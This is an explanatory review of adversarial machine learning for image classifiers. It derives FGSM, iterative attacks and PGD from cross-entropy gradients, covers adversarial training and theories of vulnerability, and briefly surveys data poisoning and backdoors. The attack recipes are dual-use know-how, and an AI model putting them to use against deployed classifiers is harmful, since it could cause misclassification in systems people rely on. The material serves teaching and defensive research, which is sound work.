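# Maximising cross-entropy loss: from adversarial examples to data poisoning

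## Cross-entropy loss, input gradients and the two kinds of attack

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, engineers run labelled examples through it, measure how wrong its answers are with a function called the loss, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label.

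Anyone who can compute this loss can also increase it. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and alter an image to increase the loss. This can produce an adversarial example, an input that looks unchanged to a person but that the classifier gets wrong. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the images from which a model will later learn. Cross-entropy is useful for both attacks, but much more directly for adversarial examples, and much of the later research is about that difference.

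### From raw scores to a loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, the logit. Logits can be negative and add up to nothing in particular, so the network passes them through the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit z and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* works through a case with three classes. For one tiny picture, the logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which sum to about 13.1, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is about 2.3, six times as much. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

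Counting errors doesn't work as a training loss, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the count doesn't indicate which way to adjust them. Cross-entropy has a slope everywhere. With respect to the logits, the slope is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector of correct ones, which for the chicken picture is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). A training step moves the logits in the opposite direction, raising the chicken logit and lowering each of the other two in proportion to the probability wrongly assigned to it. As the classifier grows more confident in the right answer, all three numbers shrink towards zero.

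An attacker who maximises cross-entropy is maximising a smooth substitute for misclassification, and a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. With three classes, a loss below ln 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct answer, because the right class has more than half of the probability. A loss above ln 3 (1.10) guarantees a wrong one, because the right class has less than a third and some other class must have more. Between these thresholds, the answer can be right or wrong. The upper threshold rises to 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with a thousand, so this uncertain range widens as the number of classes grows.

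### Two gradients from one loss

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. The loss depends on the weights θ, the input x and the label y, so it has a gradient with respect to the weights and another with respect to the input. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, put the two resulting problems side by side:

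- Training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over θ, with the examples fixed.
- Attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, a small change to the input, with the weights fixed.

Both gradients come from backpropagation, which starts at the loss and applies the chain rule backwards, layer by layer. Training requires only the gradient with respect to the weights, but continuing back to the pixels takes little extra computation.

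Softmax regression, the simplest classifier, illustrates the difference. Its single layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is the value of that weight's pixel times the error on that weight's class. The slope with respect to a pixel is the sum, over all classes, of the pixel's weight for each class times the error on that class. Suppose one pixel of the chicken picture has weight 2 for cat, −1 for chicken and 1 for dog. Its slope is 2 × 0.21 + (−1) × (−0.31) + 1 × 0.10, or 0.83. Brightening the pixel by 0.03, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, raises the loss by about 0.025.

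That is a negligible amount, but the attacker has the corresponding number for every pixel and can move each one in the direction that increases the loss, so the small increases add up. Random noise lacks this coordination. Mądry and colleagues say that noise rarely turns an image into an adversarial example, while changes along a calculated direction often do.

An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label and succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack uses the same procedure with the sign reversed, to lower the loss on a wrong label chosen by the attacker.

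A model can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without any fault in its training. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over examples drawn from some natural source of pictures. It does not constrain the loss on the worst picture near each example, and Mądry and colleagues argue that poor performance on that picture is therefore unsurprising.

### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on δ, the attack is trivial, because the attacker can replace the chicken with a photograph of a dog. Researchers therefore limit the size of δ to at most ε. They most often measure size with the max norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single entry, so all the pixel values can change at once, each by up to ε.

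Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a reason for this choice in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and discard any detail finer than one step on that scale. A classifier should not react to changes smaller than the sensor can record, however many pixels they affect.

The budget that later became customary for colour images, 8/255, is eight of these steps. A red, green or blue value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. People seldom notice this, but it exceeds what the sensor discards, so the original justification no longer strictly applies. The budget is now a working convention for "looks the same to a person". The right size also depends on the data. For handwritten digits, where nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, Goodfellow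 and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 and noted that people can still read the result.

The main alternative limits the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and it permits quite different attacks. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74. Under a Euclidean limit of that size, an attacker could instead turn one black pixel white and leave the rest of the picture untouched. Neither norm measures what people see, since a picture shifted sideways by a pixel or two looks the same to a viewer but can lie far outside both limits.

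Most of the experiments use images from three datasets. MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, according to *The MNIST Database* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. ImageNet, begun in 2009, is much larger. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a model "trained on ImageNet" has usually been trained on the 1,000-class subset from a 2012 competition. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that this subset has over a million training images.

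### Evasion and poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and fixed, and the attacker changes an input so that the model misclassifies it. A poisoning attack happens during training. The attacker inserts or modifies some of the training data, and the damage appears later, on inputs that the attacker may never touch.

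Evasion and poisoning attacks are both older than deep learning. In 2004, researchers showed how to evade linear spam filters. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, another group poisoned spam filters with messages full of words from legitimate email. The filters learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block real email.

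The spam attack was an availability attack, which lowers a model's overall performance until it is unreliable. Other poisoning attacks target a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a wrong answer whenever it appears. Availability attacks are the crudest of these and the easiest to notice. According to Vassilev and colleagues, ordinary monitoring of accuracy will usually reveal them. Maximising a loss is also a more natural objective for availability attacks than for the other kinds.

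Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. An attacker who does can cause harm by mislabelling training images. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the examples but someone else labels them. This happens in malware detection when attackers submit files to a shared platform and antivirus tools assign the labels.

The main mathematical difference between evasion and poisoning is whether the model's weights stay fixed. In evasion they do, and the input gradient points directly towards a higher loss on the input under attack. In poisoning the weights depend on the training data, so changing a training image changes the model, and the attacker wants that future model to have a high loss on other images. Work on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, posed the problem in this form from 2012 onwards. The gradient of an existing model's loss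 on a training image shows how to make the image hard for that model, but only experiments can settle whether a new model will learn something harmful from it.

The division by stages also assumes that training ends before use begins. Some systems keep updating on the inputs they receive, so a single altered input to such a system can be both a query and training data.

### What the attacker knows

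Computing an input gradient requires the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. Grey-box covers the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

Few outsiders have white-box access to a commercial system. Researchers still assume it because it approximates the worst case, so a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge should survive weaker ones. But a model that fails under white-box attack may still be fairly secure against the attacks it receives in practice.

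A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by sending many slightly different inputs and comparing the returned scores. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary between classes instead. Recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it with full access, and send those to the target. This works only because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another.

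Poisoning does not fit neatly into these categories. Even an attacker who knows the whole training procedure cannot read the target model's weights, because that model has not been trained yet. The attacker must compute gradients on another model, called the crafting model, and hope that the effect carries over to the target.

Attackers may not often use gradients against real systems. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation.

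### The state of knowledge at the end of 2013

In 2013 two groups independently applied gradients to the problem. Battista Biggio and colleagues used them to evade linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) applied them to deep networks for image recognition and introduced the term "adversarial examples".

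Their attack was targeted. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for a change r that made the following sum as small as possible, while every pixel of the altered image stayed between 0 and 1:

c · ‖r‖ + loss(θ, x + r, l)

The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second is low when the network confidently assigns the wrong label. The constant c sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. If c is too large, minimising the sum leaves the image nearly unchanged, and the attack fails. If c is too small, the attack succeeds with a larger change than it needs. Szegedy and colleagues therefore searched over values of c, and for each value they ran L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss. They were looking for the smallest change that would work, whereas the fast methods that followed from 2014 fix the size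 of the change and maximise the loss.

On ImageNet, the altered pictures were so close to the originals that people could not tell them apart. The L-BFGS search was slow because it ran a separate optimisation of many steps for every image. Szegedy and colleagues saw some benefit from training networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, but the slow search kept them from pursuing this far.

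The examples also transferred to networks with a different architecture and even to networks trained on different data. In one comparison between two networks with no training images in common, examples built for one raised the other's error rate only to 5.9%, but to 43% after the researchers amplified the same perturbations. So the perturbations pointed in directions that also affected the second network, but they had to be larger to have much effect. This transfer was hard to explain if each network had merely memorised quirks of its own training set.

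Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples exist because deep networks compute highly nonlinear functions, with "pockets" of wrong answers scattered so thinly among the images that a random test would almost never land in one. Goodfellow and colleagues later summarised the speculation of the time as "extreme nonlinearity", perhaps made worse by too little regularisation, the family of techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. A finding from 2013 already fitted this explanation poorly, because softmax regression also had adversarial examples even though it has no hidden layers and can draw only flat boundaries between its classes.

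## 2014: one gradient step that raises the loss

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues took the vulnerability of softmax regression as evidence against extreme nonlinearity as the cause of adversarial examples. They argued that a linear function of many inputs is already vulnerable, and that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. The same reasoning gave them an attack that took much less computation than the L-BFGS search, because it needed only a single gradient.

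### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one slope gᵢ for each of the n pixel values. Close to the original image, the loss changes almost in a straight line:

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker cannot affect the first term and wants the rest to be as large as possible, with no δᵢ larger than ε in either direction. Under the max norm, changing one pixel uses up none of the allowance for the others, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. Where the slope is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative, −ε. For all pixels at once, this gives

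δ = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the slopes. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes a reference implementation that can also clip the result so that no pixel is darker than black or brighter than white.

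With this δ, the straight-line formula predicts that the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule for other norms. Under a Euclidean limit, for example, the best step follows the gradient itself, and the predicted rise is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

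FGSM uses only the sign of each slope and ignores its size. A pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as the most influential one, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and moving one less would not let another move more. High confidence therefore offers little protection, since it makes the gradient small but leaves the signs available and the step the same size.

FGSM's weakness is its linear approximation of the loss. The slopes are correct at the original image but may change before the step is complete. A different δ may then raise the loss more, and where the loss curves strongly, FGSM can even lower it.

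### Why tiny changes add up

Logistic regression, the two-class version of softmax regression, needs no approximation. Its single logit, z, is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so it is exactly linear in the pixels. If z is the logit in favour of the correct class, that class has probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss always rises as z falls, so maximising it means making z as low as possible. The best attack darkens each pixel by ε where its weight is positive and brightens it by ε where its weight is negative. If the n weights have an average size of m, the logit falls by εmn.

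Suppose an image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 inputs, and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. The clean image has a logit of 2, so the correct class has a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With ε = 0.05, each pixel shifts the logit by only 0.005, but all 784 shifts are in the same direction and add up to 3.92. The logit drops to −1.92 and the probability to 0.13, while the loss rises to 2.06.

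If the attacker changes every pixel by the same amount but picks the signs at random, most of the shifts cancel. The logit typically moves by 0.005 × √784, or about 0.14, which leaves the answer unchanged. The calculated signs move the logit 28 times as far here, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", comparing it to hiding a message inside a picture. The classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even though the picture contains much stronger patterns.

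With three or more classes, FGSM is no longer exact even for a linear model. Each class has its own weights, and usually no single change to the image can align with all of them.

### What the attack did to real classifiers

On logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues then attacked several other models:

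| Model | Test images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Ensemble of 12 maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
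| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

In a maxout network, each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. The budgets for the two datasets are on different scales. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range and plainly visible. After preprocessing, the CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a budget of 0.1 is about a fifth of that.

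The generative model and the ensemble were tests of rival explanations. Learning what digits look like, as well as how to tell them apart, did not protect the generative model, which misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and nearly all the attacked ones. Averaging twelve networks to cancel out their individual errors helped very little. The ensemble's error was 87.9% even when the attack used the gradient of just one member.

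By contrast, a radial basis function (RBF) network gives a confident answer only near a learned centre. The one Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified more than half of the attacked images, but with an average confidence of 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. However, it generalised poorly. When they tried to train deeper networks with enough RBF-like behaviour to resist attack, the networks had high error even on their training data.

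In the work's best-known result, FGSM made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, gives the confidences as 57.7% for panda before the change and 99.3% for gibbon after it. The two pictures look identical. The change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image, according to *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a follow-up article by Goodfellow on KDnuggets. The attack modified the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, so saving the result as an ordinary 8-bit file would have erased the change. The example is therefore better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of a practical threat.

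### The linear explanation applied to deep networks

The εmn calculation applies to linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues extended it to deep networks by arguing that these also behave almost linearly. A rectified linear unit, the most common component, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Maxout units are also made of linear pieces. Even networks built from S-shaped functions work mostly in the middle of the S, where the curve is nearly straight. Engineers prefer these designs because gradients pass through them well, so the near-linearity that makes a network easy to train would also make it easy to attack.

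Their first piece of evidence was the success of a one-step attack. For the second, they moved an image of a 4 steadily along the FGSM direction and recorded the ten logits. The logits followed a few nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny scattered pockets, because a moving image would enter and leave such pockets repeatedly.

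Broad regions would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. To fool a second model, a perturbation only needs to point partly along that model's gradient and be large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, and so share many of the directions that fool them.

To test this, Goodfellow et al. built adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to softmax regression and the RBF network. When softmax regression and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, which is less linear than softmax regression, the figure was 54.3%. This supports the idea that the models share a linear component, but it doesn't explain all of their common mistakes.

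A linear function keeps growing with distance, so a linear model should also be very confident on meaningless images that resemble nothing in the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to the MNIST maxout network, it assigned more than half of the probability to a single digit 98.35% of the time, while the RBF network never did.

### The first adversarial training with FGSM

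Because FGSM is cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could create new adversarial examples at every training step, always aimed at the current weights. They replaced the usual loss with an average of two:

½ loss(θ, x, y) + ½ loss(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y)

Adversarial training was mainly meant to lower the error on clean images, and it cut a maxout network's error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged each layer from 240 units to 1,600 and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide how long to train. The average error over five runs was 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the larger network's error was 1.14%, so the improvement did not come from its size. The drop from 1.14% to 0.782% means about 36 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test digits.

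Robustness improved far more, with error on FGSM examples falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples built on the original network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, while examples built on the new network fooled the original 40.9% of the time. When the new network misclassified an example, its average confidence was still 81.4%. All these figures come from one-step attacks, and attacks with more steps later broke networks trained this way.

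As controls, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on images with +ε or −ε added to each pixel at random, and another on images with a random amount between −ε and +ε added to each pixel. The networks' error rates on FGSM examples were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no defence. The noise helped little because, as the 784-pixel calculation shows, random changes hardly move the logit, so training almost never included a difficult example.

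Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later explained that training with FGSM penalises steep slopes of the loss with respect to the input. For small ε, the second term of the averaged loss equals the first plus ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, so the average is the ordinary loss plus half of that product. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with an explicit penalty of this kind had almost the same accuracy and vulnerability as networks trained on adversarial examples.

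For logistic regression, the worst-case loss has an exact formula, ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − z)), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The ε‖w‖₁ term resembles weight decay, an older technique that adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. But this term acts on the logit, and its effect fades once the classifier is right by a wide margin, while the weight-decay penalty remains. In the maxout experiments, a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck above 5% training error, while adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

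Theorists still study this simple case. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that if the two classes are suitably separable, gradient descent on the worst-case loss converges to a weight direction that depends on the attack budget and differs from the one ordinary training finds. The proof allows any constant step size, whereas an earlier one required step sizes exponentially small in the number of inputs.

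### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the linear explanation, which they described as generally accepted by then, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They began with the claim about dimension. The shift εmn grows with the number of pixels, but the logit of the clean image can grow too. If each pixel of the 784-pixel picture is turned into four and the weights stay at 0.1, the attack lowers the logit by 15.68 instead of 3.92. Without a constant term, the clean logit also quadruples, from 2 to 8, so the attack is no stronger relative to it.

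Tanay and Griffin checked this on MNIST 3s and 7s, using linear support vector machines on images of 28 by 28 and 200 by 200 pixels. To make the classifiers mislabel 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the smaller images and 31 for the larger ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The altered digits looked equally distorted at both sizes.

They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was random noise on the left half and either solid black or solid white on the right half. A linear classifier learned to give the left half no weight and every pixel in the right half equal weight. Following its gradient turned a black right half grey and then white, so by the time the classifier's label changed, a person would also have labelled the image differently. Linear behaviour alone is therefore not enough to produce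 adversarial examples.

Their third objection was that the MNIST evidence concerned a different phenomenon. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s are visible and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the panda perturbation is invisible and looks like noise. An explanation of the MNIST perturbations does not necessarily apply to the panda one.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the dimension argument differently. Engineers normally start a network with smaller weights when each unit has more inputs, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. With n inputs, the typical weight is proportional to 1/√n, so the attack's effect grows with √n instead of n. With four times as many pixels, the weights in the example would be 0.05 and the shift would be 7.84, twice the original. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture,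 most of the picture's contributions cancel and the clean logit stays about the same size, so the attacker does gain.

They proved this square-root growth for untrained networks with a wide range of architectures, then tested it on trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, while vulnerability rose roughly as predicted. Strong adversarial training weakened the trend and eventually removed it.

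This is compatible with the result of Tanay and Griffin. The weights of their regularised linear classifiers followed the difference between the two digits, so a larger image strengthened the real signal as much as the attack. The networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues apparently kept some of the randomness of their starting weights. Vulnerability depends on how well the weights match the real differences between classes, and a poor match does more harm when the image has more pixels.

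### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin offered their own explanation, based on where the boundary lies. Suppose data has two measurements, and the classes differ in the horizontal one while the vertical one hardly varies, so the points lie almost on a horizontal line. An upright boundary halfway between the classes separates them well. A boundary tilted until it is nearly flat still crosses the line at the same place, so it classifies almost every point the same way, but a short vertical move can now carry a point across it.

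In one calculation, the vertical variance is a millionth of the horizontal variance. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the points, but it shrinks the distance from a typical point to the boundary to about 16% of what it was. The tilt barely affects test accuracy because natural data hardly vary in the vertical direction.

A classifier can acquire such a tilt by overfitting, because small accidental differences between training examples can help to separate them even in directions where the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin found that the boundaries of support vector machines stayed close to upright under strong regularisation but could tilt when it was weak. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt in deep networks. Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers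 only flat boundaries, so applying their idea to deep networks remains an analogy.

### Steep or straight?

Another objection to the linear explanation is that a deep network's loss can curve strongly within the budget. If the loss were linear there, FGSM would be the best possible attack, and extra steps would add nothing. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) compares FGSM with a 20-step attack on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 4/255. An ordinarily trained network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under the 20-step attack. Further training on adversarial examples made the loss straighter, and the figures rose to 61.0% and 56.9%.

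They then trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. Against attacks with a budget of 8/255, one such network kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and Gowal (2019) also trained networks so that the loss was close to linear near the training images, and reached 47% accuracy on ImageNet under a strong attack with a budget of 4/255.

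These results contradict Goodfellow and colleagues' advice to look for ways of training more nonlinear models, but not the arithmetic in their explanation. A linear function is vulnerable when it is steep, and a robust network needs a loss that is both shallow and fairly straight. The size of the budget also matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that slopes alone accounted for most of the vulnerability at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a third of the budget Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for their comparison.

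*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves the linear account for networks with a single hidden layer and random weights. When the input has n coordinates, its length is √n, while the output and the length of its gradient are both of the order of 1. If the hidden units are smooth, the curvature is only of the order of 1/√n, so the gradient hardly changes nearby. A single step of roughly constant length is then enough to reverse the sign of the output, and this step shrinks relative to the input as n grows. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for a broader family of hidden units. Neither proof covers the effect of training on these networks.

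### What later work kept

Goodfellow soon co-authored *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which explored another cause, the shape of the data. For a simple artificial dataset, the paper proves a bound that relates a classifier's error rate to the average distance to the nearest mistake. Under this bound, when the data has many dimensions, most points can be close to a mistake even if the error rate is very low. Other researchers hold that the perturbations are useful features that people cannot see.

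The most lasting idea is that many small effects add up when an attacker coordinates them. Gorton and Lewis (2025) return to it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They argue that networks store more features than they have units, so the features overlap slightly, and an attacker can activate many overlapping features a little so that together they outweigh the one that matters. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more overlap made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. For a full-size image classifier, they could show only that an indirect measure of overlap was lower in robust versions.

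Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the linear theory foundational but say it does not easily explain why multi-step attacks work better than FGSM. They examined the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real images of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. A set that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, down to about 250, but this correlation does not establish the cause. Salvatore and colleagues add that researchers have no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

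The attack has held up better than the theory behind it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats FGSM as a lower bound on attack strength, so a model that fails against it is not robust in any meaningful sense. Withstanding FGSM proves much less, as shown by the network that kept 38.0% accuracy against one step but only 0.2% against twenty.

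## 2016 to 2018: from one step to many

FGSM computes the slope of the loss for each pixel once, at the original image, and then moves every pixel by the whole budget. On a curved loss surface, a slope can change sign partway through that move. Suppose that brightening one pixel by δ changes the loss by 4δ − 100δ², and that the budget is 0.05. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM brightens the pixel by 0.05, which lowers the loss by 0.05. The loss peaks at δ = 0.02, where it is 0.04 higher than at the start. An attacker who moves in steps of 0.01 and recomputes the slope after each one reaches the peak in two steps and stops there, because the slope is zero. In a real image, changing one pixel also alters the slopes for the others, so the signs computed at the start can become wrong even sooner.

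A larger perturbation budget does little to strengthen a single-step attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported that the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 had an error rate of 63% to 69% under FGSM with budgets between 2/255 and 32/255. Increasing the budget sixteenfold therefore raised the error rate by at most about six percentage points.

### Small steps with clipping

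A few months earlier, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had split the single move into many small ones. Their basic iterative method starts at the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss on the correct label, recomputed at the current image xₜ. The clip function returns any pixel that has strayed too far to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel that started at 250 must stay between 242 and 255, because no pixel can be brighter than white.

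Each step changed a pixel by one level. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. This is enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of its range, with a few left over in case it changes direction. Later researchers often call the method I-FGSM and divide the budget evenly among the steps, so that no pixel can exceed the budget.

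The same work introduced a targeted form. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the network confuse one breed of sled dog with another. To get more serious mistakes, Kurakin and colleagues picked the class y′ that the network considered least likely for the original image and lowered the loss on that label:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α · sign(gradient of loss(θ, xₜ, y′)))

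In the at-scale study by Kurakin and colleagues, Inception v3 misclassified 65% of images under FGSM, 78% under the basic iterative method and almost 100% under the least-likely-class method, all with a budget of 16/255. These figures count any wrong answer, so the least-likely-class method, which aims at one wrong class, caused more errors than the two untargeted methods. With the same budget and ten steps of an untargeted iterative attack, a later group fooled Inception v3 every time on images it had classified correctly before the attack.

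### PGD and the min-max formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the iterative attack as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints. Their update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where Π, the projection, moves a point to the nearest one within the budget. Under the max norm this amounts to clipping each pixel, so the steps are the same as in the basic iterative method. The difference is the starting point. PGD first adds a random amount between −ε and +ε to each pixel, which lets an attacker run it several times from different places and keep the best result.

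*On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) describes PGD as an approximation to a smooth path that increases the loss and, once it reaches the edge of the perturbation budget, moves along that edge. Smaller steps follow the path more closely. FGSM is the crudest version, with a single step as long as the budget.

Mądry and colleagues put attack and training into a single formula:

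min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low on those changed images. FGSM and PGD are both approximate ways to solve the inner problem. The 2014 version of adversarial training also fits the formula, except that it averaged the loss on attacked images with the loss on clean ones.

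The formula defines what a robust classifier must achieve without reference to any particular attack. If the inner maximum for an image is below ln 2, the classifier classifies every permitted version of that image correctly. But PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum, since a better attack might find a higher loss. A low loss under PGD therefore suggests robustness but doesn't guarantee it.

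### Danskin's theorem

Training on this objective requires the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, shows that one can find the worst δ, hold it fixed, and take the ordinary gradient of the loss on the altered image. Changing the weights also changes which δ is worst, but this adds nothing to the gradient, because at a maximum no small permitted shift in δ can raise the loss to first order. In logistic regression, for example, differentiating the worst-case loss, ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − z)), with respect to a weight gives the same gradient that ordinary training would compute on the attacked image.

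Adversarial training can therefore alternate between running PGD on a batch of images and taking a normal training step on the results. But the theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will almost never land on a kink in the loss, and that a local maximum is still the true maximum within some smaller set of changes. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but notes that the training works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in it.

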